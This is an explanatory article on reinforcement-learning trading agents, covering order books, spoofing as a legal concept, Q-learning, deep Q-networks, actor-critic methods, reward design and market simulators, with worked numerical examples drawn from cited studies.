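# Trading agents that learn their own strategies: deep reinforcement learning in financial markets and the problem of unreadable decisions

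## What separates a strong trading AI from an ordinary trading algorithm?

A trading algorithm is a computer program that places orders to buy and sell shares, currencies, bonds or other assets. It can take in data, adjust orders and complete trades far faster than a person could. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, Rauterberg (2025) notes that a strategy's success can depend on millionths of a second. In an ordinary trading algorithm, a person has written the strategy, specifying which conditions to look for and what to do when they occur.

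A strong trading AI learns its own trading strategy and acts on it with little human direction. It usually stores the strategy in a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic. Its developers supply a measure of success, such as profit after costs, and a training process searches for behaviour that scores well. The resulting system may make money even though its developers cannot explain why it bought at 10:04 and sold at 10:05.

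Poelzig and Dittrich (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* that legislators designed the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation for human decision-makers and programs that follow preset rules, not for trading agents that learn their own strategies.

### The market in which these programs trade

Most modern exchanges run a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell an asset at stated prices. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share (the best bid) is €99.98, and the lowest offers to sell are 200 shares at €100.02 and 400 more at €100.05. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the best bid and the lowest offer to sell, here four cents.

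A trader who wants 500 shares at once buys all 200 on offer at €100.02 and then 300 at €100.05, paying about €100.04 on average. The cheapest share still on offer now costs €100.05. The trader's own order has moved the price, which economists call price impact. This effect is why large investors split big orders into small pieces, and why so much trading software exists to do this.

Many of the standing offers come from market makers, firms that quote a price to buy and a price to sell at the same time and hope to earn the spread between them. They risk losing money to informed traders, who know something about the asset's value that the price does not yet reflect. A market maker who sells to an informed buyer at €100.02 may find the share worth €101 an hour later. Market makers recover such losses from noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to such knowledge, such as needing cash,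 having to match an index or acting on a rumour. The more often a market maker expects to deal with informed traders, the wider the spread it needs.

Traders read the order book for signs of supply and demand, so false orders can mislead them. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with intent to cancel before execution" (Starkweather and Nelken, 2019, *Artificial Intent*). A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply might post a small, genuine bid at €99.98 and then offer thousands of shares at €100.06 and above. Other traders see heavy supply, expect the price to fall and sell into the small bid. The spoofer then cancels the large offers.

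### From written rules to learned strategies

Trading systems differ in how much of the strategy a person wrote. The table shows four stages, from a program written entirely by people to an agent (a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them) that learns everything except its goal and limits.

| System | Who chose the strategy | Where a person can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | A trader or programmer | In the code and the design documents |
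| Statistical forecast feeding written rules | A person; the data fixed a few weights in the forecast | In the code and in those few weights |
| Neural-network forecast feeding written rules | A person chose how to act on the forecast; training found what predicts the market | The rules are in the code; the basis of the forecast has no readable form |
| Agent that learns the whole strategy | Training, within a goal, inputs and permitted actions that people set | It has no readable form; it lies in the weights |

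Written rules can be very plain, such as Poelzig and Dittrich's example of an instruction to sell if the share price drops below 50 euros. A real example comes from the trial of Michael Coscia, the first trader American federal prosecutors charged with spoofing. Coscia had told his programmer, among other things, to bid for ten contracts if the market was two ticks wide (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move). Prosecutors were able to have the programmer describe the design on the stand. But nobody can foresee every situation in a fast and complicated market and write a response to it, which Poelzig and Dittrich see as the reason for the move to learning systems.

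A statistical forecast takes some of that burden off the programmer. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 100,000 shares over a day without pushing up the price. A common program for the job tries to match the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average over all the day's trades with larger trades counting for more. It sends more of the order when it expects heavy trading and less when it expects little. To form that expectation it can use a regression, which might read:

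expected volume in the next half hour = a + b × volume in the same half hour yesterday + c × volume in the last half hour

The computer picks a, b and c to minimize the formula's errors on past data. This is a modest form of learning from data, but anyone can read the result. If c is 0.4, a thousand extra shares traded in the last half hour raise the forecast by four hundred.

A neural network can replace the regression while the rest of the program stays the same. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), which market firms lead, describes almost exactly this case. AI models predict price and volume, while the splitting, timing and execution of the order involve no AI. Practitioners told FMSB that supplying inputs to a larger trading system is the most common use of AI in trading. Such a trade can be only partly explained. The program bought 4,000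 shares because the network forecast that 4 per cent of the day's volume would trade in that half hour, but this doesn't explain why the network forecast 4 per cent. The firm can at least compare the forecast with the actual volume.

Some systems use the model's output to choose an action, not just to make a forecast. A smart order router, for instance, may use AI to choose which exchange to send an order to. The choice is narrow, but the program makes it quickly and often.

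When an agent learns its whole strategy, no one writes the rule that turns market data into orders. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl describe one such design in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*. It uses a deep neural network to extract signals from market data and reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and error, to find the policy, which is the mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. People still make important choices when they pick the reward function (the number that training tries to raise), the data the agent receives and the actions it can take, but they do not pick the policy. FMSB gives a hypothetical example in which two corporate bond dealers each run such an agent, which adjusts its own spreads, order sizes and quotes. If one of these agents learned to widen its spread after a run of purchases, no line of code would contain that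 instruction, and its developers would find out by watching it trade.

A single firm's software often covers several of these stages at once. Azzutti and colleagues describe modern systems as "ecosystems" of algorithms that may also include people. In another of FMSB's invented cases, a currency dealer uses a language model to turn news into signals, conventional statistics to estimate risk, reinforcement learning to tune prices and execution, and hand-written limits to check every trade before it goes out. Whether such a system learned its strategy may have no single answer, so it is more useful to find out which component determined the disputed action.

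### A rule and a network side by side

One of the oldest trading rules is to buy when the average price of the last 10 days rises above the average of the last 50. Suppose the 10-day average was €100.00 on Monday and €100.30 on Tuesday, while the 50-day average was €100.10 on both days. The program buys on Tuesday. Anyone with the code and the prices can explain why, and can also work out what would have prevented the purchase. Each euro off Tuesday's closing price lowers the 10-day average by ten cents and the 50-day average by two cents, which narrows the 20-cent gap between them by eight cents. If the share had closed €2.50 lower, the two averages would have been equal and the program would not have bought.

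The code does not include the reason a crossing should predict a rise, but the person who chose the rule can give one, probably that prices that have begun to rise tend to keep rising. Others can then test whether this is true.

Now take a small network, invented here for comparison. It receives the price and the size of the ten best offers on each side of the order book, which makes 40 numbers, and it receives them for the last ten moments, which makes 400. The first layer has 100 units. Each unit multiplies all 400 inputs by its own weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum on if it is positive and zero if it is not:

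output of a unit = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₀x₄₀₀ + b)

A second layer of 100 units does the same with the outputs of the first, and a last layer turns the results into three scores, one each for buying, selling and waiting. The program takes the action with the highest score. The network has 50,503 adjustable numbers, including the constants, which is tiny by current standards.

Once training has stopped and the weights are fixed, this network is as deterministic as the moving-average rule. The same 400 inputs always produce the same order. An auditor with the weights could work through every multiplication by hand and arrive at the right order without learning why it was sensible. No single weight stands for "supply is drying up" or "a large seller has gone away". Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, compares this kind of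 knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle, a skill that a written description would do little to teach a beginner.

A trading system can be deterministic and still unreadable. Starkweather and Nelken contrast rule-based techniques, in which given inputs lead to a predictable output, with black-box techniques. But a fixed network also gives the same output for the same inputs, and FMSB treats reproducible outputs as a minimum that firms should establish for any model, even where they cannot readily explain what drove an output. Some learned systems do vary, because the developer builds in random choice or lets the agent keep learning while it trades. The same order book may then lead to a different order next week.

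Starkweather and Nelken also observe that identical implementations of a model can behave differently if they learned from different data. Two firms could run the same code and trade in opposite directions. An investigator who has the code for the moving-average rule has the strategy, but the code for a learned strategy shows only how the network calculates and perhaps how it learned, so the investigator also needs the weights.

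### What writers mean by "strong"

The word "strong" has several meanings when applied to AI, and only one of them concerns trading. In philosophy, "strong AI" is John Searle's 1980 name for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. In popular and technical writing, it often means artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people across most kinds of mental work. A strong trading AI needs neither a mind nor general ability, and it may be unable to do anything except trade one bond.

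The trading sense of "strong AI" comes mainly from lawyers. In *AI e abusi di mercato*, a study in the legal research series of Consob, the Italian securities regulator, Consulich, Maugeri and colleagues (2023) define weak AI systems as those whose outputs depend on instructions that producers, programmers or users set in advance. They define strong systems as those that can teach themselves and so produce outputs that are autonomous and unpredictable from the initial inputs. They describe the distinction as widespread among Italian scholars of private and criminal law. Three of the five authors worked at Consob, but the definition is not an official Consob one. They also say the essential feature of strong systems is the ability to find trading strategies beyond those a human trader could reasonably carry out, which leaves people unable to follow the decision fully.

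Other sources use different terms but draw the line in much the same place. Poelzig and Dittrich separate "automated" from "autonomous" trading and treat reinforcement learning as the technical basis of the autonomous kind. FMSB prefers a spectrum from simple to advanced techniques and warns that a rigid border between AI and everything else may be artificial. "Strong trading AI" is therefore a convenient label with some standing in legal scholarship, though a trader might never have heard it.

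Under the Italian definition, a strong system must learn, act by itself and be unpredictable. The last condition is doubtful, because a firm can predict what a fixed network will do by running a copy of it on the same inputs. But the firm may have no way to foresee an order without running the copy, or to describe in general terms when the network will buy.

Bathaee uses the same pair of words differently, to describe degrees of opacity. With a strong black box, nobody can determine how it reached a decision, which information was decisive, or even how its variables rank in importance, even by studying its outputs afterwards. A weak black box is also opaque, but people can probe it to get a loose ranking of what mattered, which lets them predict its behaviour in a limited and imprecise way. Bathaee needs the distinction because legal tests of intent and causation work somewhat better on weak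 black boxes than on strong ones. He calls both types idealisations, and real systems may show only some of the features of either.

A strong trading AI can therefore be a weak black box. The 400-input network above is probably a weak black box to the firm that owns it, because the firm can change one input at a time, rerun the network and see which changes alter the order. It is much closer to a strong black box for a rival or a regulator who sees only the orders that reach the market.

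### Learning, autonomy and opacity

Definitions of strong AI tend to combine learning, autonomy and opacity, though each can occur without the others. A system has learned if data, or trial and error, determined some part of its behaviour. It is autonomous if it acts without a person approving each step. It is opaque if people cannot explain its outputs with reasons they can follow and check.

The volume regression has learned, but it is neither autonomous nor opaque if it only puts a number on a trader's screen. High-frequency trading programs can be autonomous without learning or being opaque. They complete trades in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve the orders, yet Bathaee observes that they mostly run on hard-coded rules. Coscia's software needed no learning to carry out a spoofing strategy. Opacity does not require learning either. A pricing spreadsheet that a dozen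 employees have extended by hand over fifteen years, with thousands of formulas that refer to one another, may baffle everyone still at the firm, even though it only offers suggestions. Azzutti and colleagues remark that even fairly deterministic trading systems can have unintended consequences that defy human comprehension.

A model can also have just two of these properties. It can be learned and opaque but have no power to trade. Bathaee's example of opacity without a deep network is the support vector machine, an older method that sorts cases into classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The boundary is a line when there are two variables, but with several hundred it is a surface that nobody can picture, and a trader who receives a "buy" signal from the model gets no reason with it.

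A trading agent can learn its own strategy and trade on it unsupervised without being opaque. For example, an agent might distinguish only ten market conditions and choose whether to buy, sell or wait in each. Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, can store everything this agent has learned in a table of thirty numbers, one estimate of long-run reward for each action in each condition. The agent's owner can read from the table what it will do in every condition. Strategies become unreadable when the agent has to handle hundreds of inputs and a neural network replaces the table.

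Firms today restrict autonomy more than the other two properties. Azzutti and Stiehl's *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* described the trading systems of 2021 as still mainly hybrids of human and machine. Five years later, FMSB reported that no AI in current trading environments runs with full autonomy. Software outside the model checks each order against limits on price, order size and total position before it reaches the market, and human traders can step in. FMSB, which speaks for the industry, also argues that the risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task, not from the technique. That fits the examples here, since an opaque network that forecasts volume for a hand-written program can do less damage than a readable rule with few restrictions and a large credit line. In practice, "little human direction" usually means that a model picks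 the orders while people set the limits and separate software enforces them.

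## How does an agent learn to trade by trial and error?

Before training, developers decide what the agent observes, which orders it may send and how to score the results. The agent then trades many thousands of times, usually in a simulated market, and the training program adjusts the agent's policy to favour whatever scored well.

### Trading as a decision process

The usual framework is the Markov decision process. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (Ma and Huang, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward and a discount factor. In trading, the state covers prices, the order book, the agent's inventory (what it currently owns or owes) and the time left. An action is either an order, with a side (buy or sell), a size and a price, or a decision not to send one. The process is "Markov" if the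 present state contains everything from the past that helps predict what comes next.

Two published agents show how much these choices can differ. *ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021), which presents a toolkit from the bank J.P. Morgan for training agents in simulated markets, describes an agent that has to complete one large order. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) trains a market maker. In the table, a market order immediately accepts the best available price, and a lot is the smallest quantity that can be traded.

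| | Execution agent of Amrouni and colleagues | Market maker of Cheridito and Weiss |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Buy or sell 20,000 shares within four hours | Quote on both sides for ten minutes, then end with no inventory |
| Decides | Every 10 seconds | Every 30 seconds, 20 times in all |
| Public part of the state | Spread, balance of buy and sell offers, recent price changes | Best prices, volumes at the nearest price levels, recent flow of orders and cancellations |
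| Private part of the state | Share of the order completed, time used | Inventory, time, size and queue position of its own orders |
| Actions | Market order for 50 shares, limit order for 50 shares, or nothing | Any split of 2 (or 20) lots among market orders and limit orders at three price levels on each side |
| Reward | Price improvement on the starting price, with a penalty for shares left over | Change in cash and in the value of the inventory, minus an inventory penalty |

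The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward twenty decisions away counts for about 36 per cent of its full value. An agent that decides every ten seconds makes twenty decisions in a little over three minutes, so 0.95 would make it quite short-sighted. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, use 0.99 for an agent that trades over 21 steps. Cheridito and Weiss do not discount at all, which works because their agent's session has a fixed end.

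The agent sees only part of the true state, because an order book does not show what other traders intend. Two order books can look identical even though a pension fund still has 500,000 shares to sell in one case and has just finished selling in the other. Suppose both cases are equally common, and buying gains 4 cents a share if the fund has finished but loses 6 cents if it has not. Because the agent cannot tell the cases apart, it treats them as one state and learns that buying there loses 1 cent a share on average.

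Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025), in *ABIDES-MARL*, build such gaps into their simulated market. One trader knows what the asset is really worth, and another knows how much it still has to buy. The market makers see only the sum of everyone's orders, including random ones. The traders also have to choose their order sizes before they know what price they will get.

Developers can fill some of the gap by giving the agent past data. The execution agent in the table receives the last three price changes. *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step. The agent might then infer from a long run of sales that the pension fund is still active, but past data cannot reveal an intention that has not yet affected any order.

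### Q-learning

In the Q-learning table introduced earlier, each entry, written Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, the program corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The reward is r, the new state is s′, and "max" is the value of the best action available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate.

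Suppose the table gives 2.0 for buying in the current state. The agent buys and receives a reward of 1.5. In the new state, the best action has a value of 3.0. With a discount factor of 0.95, this experience suggests that buying was worth 1.5 + 0.95 × 3.0 = 4.35, which is 2.35 more than the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program moves the estimate a tenth of the way:

2.0 + 0.1 × 2.35 = 2.235

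In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein describes the learning rate as the weight on new experience relative to previous knowledge. At a rate of 1, the result of a single lucky trade would replace everything the agent had learned about that action. Luck is a serious problem in trading because most of the profit or loss on any one trade comes from price moves unrelated to the agent's choice.

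The 3.0 in the example is also an estimate, which the agent improved on earlier visits to that state. This is how Q-learning credits actions whose rewards come later. If an agent buys now and sells at a profit ten steps later, the first correction raises the value of the sale. On later runs, the higher value spreads back to the step before the sale, then to the one before that, and eventually to the purchase. Goldstein calls this basic form reactive, unlike coupled Q-learning, which has some ability to plan ahead.

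The agent also has to try actions that look inferior. If its first purchase in some state happened to lose money, the table would rank buying below waiting, and an agent that always took the top-ranked action might never buy there again. The simplest remedy, called ε-greedy, is to pick a random action some fraction ε of the time and the best-looking one otherwise. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, compares this with Boltzmann exploration, which favours actions with higher values:

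probability of action a = e^Q(s, a) / sum of e^Q(s, j) over all actions j

If the agent estimates the values of buying, waiting and selling at 2.235, 2.0 and 1.0, it buys about 48 per cent of the time, waits 38 per cent and sells 14 per cent. It still often tries an action that looks slightly worse than the best one, but tries one that looks much worse far less. Developers normally reduce exploration as training goes on and the estimates become more reliable.

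### Why a table is not enough

Byrd keeps the table small by describing the market with up to seven yes/no conditions, such as whether the agent owns stock, whether it has unfilled orders and whether selling now would meet its profit target. Seven conditions give at most 128 states. With six possible actions, the table has at most 768 entries, so an agent can try each one many times.

The order book has no such small description. Even if a developer took only the 40 prices and sizes from the earlier network example and rounded each to one of ten levels, there would be 10⁴⁰ combinations. No computer could store a table that large and, worse, the agent would almost never see the same state twice. A table also treats every state as unrelated to the others, so an agent that had learned to buy with 4,000 shares on the bid side would have to learn separately what to do with 4,001.

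A neural network can replace the table. It receives the numbers that describe the state and calculates a value for each action. Similar inputs usually give similar outputs, so the agent can apply what it has learned to order books that did not appear in its training.

The deep Q-network is the best-known method of this kind. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent feeds the current state into the network, which returns one value per action. It usually takes the action with the highest value, and sometimes a random one.
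2. The program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory of the agent's own past steps.
3. It draws a random batch of steps from that memory.
4. For each of them it calculates a target, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A second copy of the network, the target network, supplies the next value.
5. It changes the main network's weights slightly, to reduce the squared difference between the network's values and the targets.
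6. From time to time, or by a tiny amount at every step, it brings the target network into line with the main one.

With the numbers from the worked example, the target is again 4.35 and the network's estimate is 2.0. The program works out how each weight affects the error of 2.35 and shifts all the weights a little, rather than correcting a single entry. This also changes the estimates for other states. The agent has learned something general if those states resemble the current one, but otherwise the update may spoil good estimates.

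The memory and the target network make this less likely to fail. Successive snapshots of an order book are nearly identical, so a network that learned from them in order would keep adjusting to the last few minutes. A random batch from the memory mixes quiet mornings with busy afternoons. The target network keeps the targets fairly stable, whereas without it each change to the weights would also move the number the network was trying to match. Tsaknaki and colleagues add that the target network guards against overestimation, which arises because the highest of several noisy estimates is often too high.

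Amrouni and colleagues use a deep Q-network for a simple day-trading agent. Once a minute, the agent chooses to buy 100 shares, sell 100 or hold. Its inputs are its own holdings, the balance of the order book, the spread, the gap between the last trade and the mid-price (halfway between the best bid and the lowest offer), and the last three changes in the mid-price. Its reward is the change in the value of its cash and shares since the previous minute.

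### Choosing an order size

A deep Q-network needs one output for each action. That works for a choice among three actions, but an order can have any size. One solution is to give the agent a short list of sizes, as *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) does by allowing only 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The agent then cannot discover when 30 per cent would be better.

Actor-critic methods avoid the list by using two networks. The actor takes in the state and outputs an action, and the critic estimates how good states or actions are. Tsaknaki and colleagues use an actor-critic method called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Their actor takes in the agent's inventory, the time and the price, and outputs one number between −15 and 15, the amount to sell or buy.

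During training, the program adds random noise to this number so that the agent tries nearby order sizes, and gradually reduces the noise. Like a deep Q-network, it stores each step in memory and draws batches of 128. The critic learns from a target much like the one above, except that the actor proposes the next action, so the program doesn't have to search every possible order size for the best one.

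The actor learns from the critic. Suppose the actor proposes to buy 4 units, and the critic values this at 1.20 but would value 4.1 units at 1.23. The larger order has the higher value, so the program changes the actor's weights to make it buy slightly more in that state. Repeated over many states, these small changes produce the strategy. If the critic is wrong, they can also produce a bad strategy, because the actor will move towards any order size that the critic overvalues.

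Cheridito and Weiss use an actor that returns probabilities instead of a single action. Their critic estimates the expected reward from the current state until the end of the session. The program subtracts this estimate from the reward the agent actually earned, and the difference is called the advantage. If the critic estimated 5.0 and the agent earned 6.2, the advantage is 1.2, and the program makes the action more probable in similar states. If the agent earned less than 5.0, the program makes the action less probable.

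A market maker may earn 6.2 in a single session by luck, so Cheridito and Weiss average over 1,280 simulated sessions before each change to the weights. They make 800 changes, which takes more than a million ten-minute sessions, or roughly a century of ordinary stock-market days. They also leave the randomness in place after training, so their agent can respond to the same order book in different ways, whereas a DDPG agent without the added noise always gives the same response.

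Mohl and colleagues and Cheridito and colleagues both use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common actor-critic method. PPO also raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage, but in each round of learning it removes the incentive to change that probability by more than a set fraction, often about a fifth in either direction. This helps prevent a few lucky sessions from overturning the whole policy.

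### Designing the reward

The methods above will pursue any reward, so the developer's formula largely decides what kind of trader emerges. A common form is:

reward = gain in value − trading costs − λ × |inventory|

The gain values the agent's holdings at the mid-price. Trading costs include fees, the spread and price impact. The last term penalizes the size of the position, whether the agent owns shares or owes them, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty is not an actual expense. Developers add it because a large position can lose a lot if the price moves the wrong way.

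Suppose an agent owns 10 shares and predicts that the price will rise by 3 cents before its next decision. Selling costs 1 cent a share. The table shows the agent's expected reward in cents for the next step only. The penalty in the last row is based on the square of the inventory, so it grows faster than the position.

| Penalty | Keep all 10 | Sell 5 | Sell all 10 | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
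| None | 30 | 10 | −10 | Keep all |
| 1 cent per share held | 20 | 5 | −10 | Keep all |
| 5 cents per share held | −20 | −15 | −10 | Sell all |
| 0.4 cents × (shares held)² | −10 | 0 | −10 | Sell half |

The forecast and the trading costs are the same in every row. An observer who saw the agent sell everything might conclude that it had forecast a fall, when it had forecast a rise and sold because of a strict penalty.

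Cheridito and Weiss trained their market maker with and without a penalty for holding inventory. In a market of traders who place orders at random, an agent with two lots to place earned an average of 7.95 ticks per lot without the penalty, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary) of 8.20. With a penalty of a hundredth of a tick for each lot held at each decision, the average fell to 6.03 and the standard deviation to 2.81. The penalty therefore cut profit by about a quarter and variation by about two-thirds. The same penalty reduced variation less in a market that also contained traders who follow imbalances in the order book, where the standard deviation fell from 3.55 to 2.40. Cheridito and Weiss suggest that a penalty that adapts to market conditions might work better there.

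Some rewards treat gains and losses differently. One formula that Mohl and colleagues test counts losses on inventory in full but only a fraction of the gains. If the fraction is 0.2, a 10-cent rise in the inventory's value adds 2 cents to the reward, and a 10-cent fall subtracts 10. This discourages the agent from betting on price moves and leaves the spread as its main source of reward.

That experiment also shows how a sensible-looking reward can produce a useless trader. Mohl and colleagues' market makers mostly learned not to trade. None made a net profit, and they lost about 0.2 ticks on average, though this still beat a standard formula for market making. The reward added up gains and losses over every share traded instead of averaging them per share, so an agent whose trades tended to lose money could avoid losses by not trading. The inventory penalty made inactivity even more common.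 The simulation also contributed, because it cancelled the agent's old orders at every step, so the agent lost its place in the queue.

Developers can also use the reward to impose a deadline. Amrouni and colleagues give their execution agent a penalty of 100 for each share it fails to trade in time. Mohl and colleagues' execution agent traded much faster than a program that spreads its orders evenly over time, even though it had no explicit instruction to hurry. They attributed this to a similar penalty.

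The timing of the reward affects how quickly an agent learns. Byrd credits the agent with a gain or loss only when it closes a position, and deducts a small amount for every request it sends to the exchange. An agent that buys early and sells much later gets little guidance in between. Cheridito and Weiss instead credit the agent with each change in the value of its inventory as it happens. Over a whole session these changes cancel out of the total, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent gets feedback on a purchase within thirty seconds.

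Reversing the sign of a single term can change the strategy an agent learns. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' model, the agent starts and ends with no inventory. It learned to buy first and sell at the end with their original formula, but learned to sell first when they reversed the sign of the price term.

### Where the experience comes from

An agent that needs a century of practice cannot get it on a live exchange, and its early, mostly random orders would lose real money. Developers therefore train it on recorded market data, in a simulated market, or both.

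With historical replay, the program plays back past prices or orders while the agent trades. The agent can learn patterns that occurred in the past, such as how often a surplus of buy offers came before a price rise, but not how its own trades move prices. In a simple replay of prices, the next price is the same whether the agent buys 500 shares or 50,000, so an agent with a good forecast will learn to trade far too much. Ma and Huang warn that this mismatch between training and live trading can seriously harm performance.

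Limit orders add another difficulty, because the recording does not show whether anyone would have accepted an offer that was never made in the real market, so the developer has to guess. Mohl and colleagues partly address this by replaying individual orders instead of prices. They merged the agents' orders into about 400 million recorded orders for Amazon shares, covering one year. At each step, a simulated exchange processes the agents' orders and then the next 100 recorded messages by its normal matching rules.

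The agent's purchase can now use up shares that a recorded buyer would otherwise have bought. But the recorded traders still send the same orders they sent on the day, so none of them cancels an offer or raises a price in response to the agent. An agent that trains repeatedly on the same year may also memorise that year's chance events, a problem known as overfitting.

A simulated market replaces the recording with programs that can react. The best-known simulator for this work is ABIDES, which Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) designed to hold tens of thousands of trading agents and one exchange. To explain its purpose, they give the example of buying a million IBM shares at 10 a.m. In a real market, nobody can observe the same day both with and without that purchase. ABIDES can run the day twice, changing only whether the purchase happens. Each agent has its own stream of random numbers,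 so if another trader behaves differently in the second run, the cause is the changed market and not a different random draw.

Byrd and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated traders who estimated a share's value from noisy observations of its historical price. They placed a single large buy order at 10 a.m. on a simulated 30 September 2008. The price jumped and stayed higher for some time, even though the other traders tended to push it back towards its historical path.

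The result also shows why a simulator needs checking before an agent learns from it. The buyer's average profit rose from $2,633 to $12,502 as its order grew from 30 to 190 per cent of the shares on offer near the best price, because its own purchase had raised the value of the shares it held. An agent learning in that market would be rewarded for placing enormous orders, though real traders might not let it keep the profit.

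The original ABIDES ran each simulation without pausing, which made it awkward for reinforcement learning. Amrouni and colleagues changed it to pause whenever the learning agent is due to act. The program passes the state to the agent, receives an action and resumes the simulation until the next decision. The learning method stays outside the simulator, so a researcher can replace a deep Q-network with PPO without rebuilding the market.

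What an agent learns in a simulator depends on the traders its developers put there. Cheridito and Weiss trained their market maker in simulated markets with several different groups of traders. Among random traders, an agent with 20 lots made about 75 per cent of its completed trades with orders it had placed at the best prices. When the market included traders who followed the order book, that share fell to 62 per cent, because the agent moved more orders away from the best prices to avoid trading just before the price turned against it. The average profit from a fixed rule of always quoting at the best prices fell from 3.84 ticks per lot in the first market to 0.73 in the second. The learned agent earned 4.66 and 4.99, but it had trained separately for each market.

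Those simulated traders react to the order book, but they follow fixed rules and don't learn. Cheridito and colleagues extended ABIDES so that several agents can learn at once. Their simulator collects every agent's observations before any agent acts, so that none sees another's order too early. They found that a strategy trained against a fixed formula for price impact did poorly once market makers could adapt. When the market makers had an information advantage, they learned to exploit a buyer whose orders were predictable.

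Realistic simulation takes detailed data and a lot of computing power, so as a compromise Ma and Huang train their agent on historical data but judge each action by the worst result within a set of plausible market responses. Earlier methods of this kind treated a rise and a fall in price as equally plausible after a purchase, but theirs treats a rise as more plausible, since buying normally pushes prices up. In tests that added simulated price impact to real data, their agent outperformed the alternatives and held up better as its trades grew larger. But they acknowledge that the set may still include responses worse than anything the real market would produce, which would make the agent too cautious.

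## Where do the profits that an agent finds come from?

A reward for profit does not specify how the agent should earn it. Traders have long known four legitimate ways: forecasting short-term price moves, splitting large orders to lower their cost, earning the spread, and anticipating other traders' orders. An agent can learn any of these simply because some actions earn more than others during training. The same process can lead it to manipulate prices, which a later section covers.

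### Forecasting prices

The order book itself offers a simple forecast. When it holds more offers to buy than to sell, the next price move is more likely to be up. A common measure of this is the imbalance:

imbalance = (buy volume − sell volume) / (buy volume + sell volume)

With 600 shares on the buy side and 200 on the sell side, the imbalance is 0.5. Suppose the price rises by 0.6 cents on average after an imbalance of this size. Shares that an agent happens to buy in this state tend to gain value, so training raises its estimate of what buying there is worth, without the developer having to identify imbalance as a signal.

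Trading on a correct forecast can still lose money if the predicted price move is smaller than the spread. With a one-cent spread, the agent buys half a cent above the mid-price and sells half a cent below it, so if the mid-price rises by 0.6 cents in between, the agent loses 0.4 cents. An agent trained with realistic trading costs should learn not to trade on this signal alone, but the signal can still help it time a purchase it has to make anyway.

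Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) tested forecasting over longer periods in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*. They simulated a market for ten US stocks, using data on investors' holdings from 1982 to 2021. Returns were partly predictable because investor demand and company characteristics, such as profitability, tended to move back towards their averages. Each agent saw the price and the characteristics, then chose what share of its wealth to put into one stock. Its reward was the return over the next period. It could not borrow or sell short, and its only trading cost was its own price impact.

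A single agent with wealth equal to 1 per cent of the stock's market value earned about 3.7 per cent a period, compared with 4.6 per cent for an ideal trader who knew the equations behind the market. The agent had learned to invest more when expected returns were higher. Larger agents correctly invested a smaller share of their wealth, because their purchases pushed up the price they paid.

Agents did much worse when several learned together. Five agents whose combined wealth was 10 per cent of the stock's value lost about 1.8 per cent a period, while ideal traders would have earned 1.2 per cent. This was partly because each agent's exploratory trades moved the price, which made it harder for the others to learn what predicted returns. Gufler and colleagues found that an agent trained alongside ideal traders earned 2.8 per cent more in the same final market. Testing one small agent on past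 prices would not show how agents hinder each other's learning.

### Splitting a large order

Suppose a fund has to sell 10,000 shares. For every 1,000 shares it sells in a single sale, the price it receives falls by 2 cents, and the order book recovers before the next sale. Between sales, the price moves at random with a standard deviation of 10 cents.

If the fund sells the whole block at once, it receives 20 cents less per share and loses €2,000. If it makes ten sales of 1,000 shares, it loses only 2 cents per share, or €200 in total. But it still holds 9,000 shares during the first price move, 8,000 during the second, and so on.

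| Number of equal sales | Average cost | Standard deviation of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2,000 | €0 |
| 2 | €1,000 | €500 |
| 5 | €400 | €1,095 |
| 10 | €200 | €1,688 |

Splitting the block into ten sales costs far less on average than selling it all at once, but if price moves follow a bell curve, there is about a one in seven chance that it will cost more.

The standard treatment of this trade-off is the Almgren-Chriss model, which also allows for a lasting effect of each sale on the price. Macrì and Lillo (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Execution when Liquidity is Time-Varying*, give its solution. A seller who starts with X shares and must finish by time T should still hold this many at time t:

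shares left = X × sinh(ω(T − t)) / sinh(ωT)

Here sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The number ω increases with the price's volatility and the seller's dislike of risk, and decreases with price impact. The formula gives equal sales when ω is close to zero and puts most of the selling early when ω is large.

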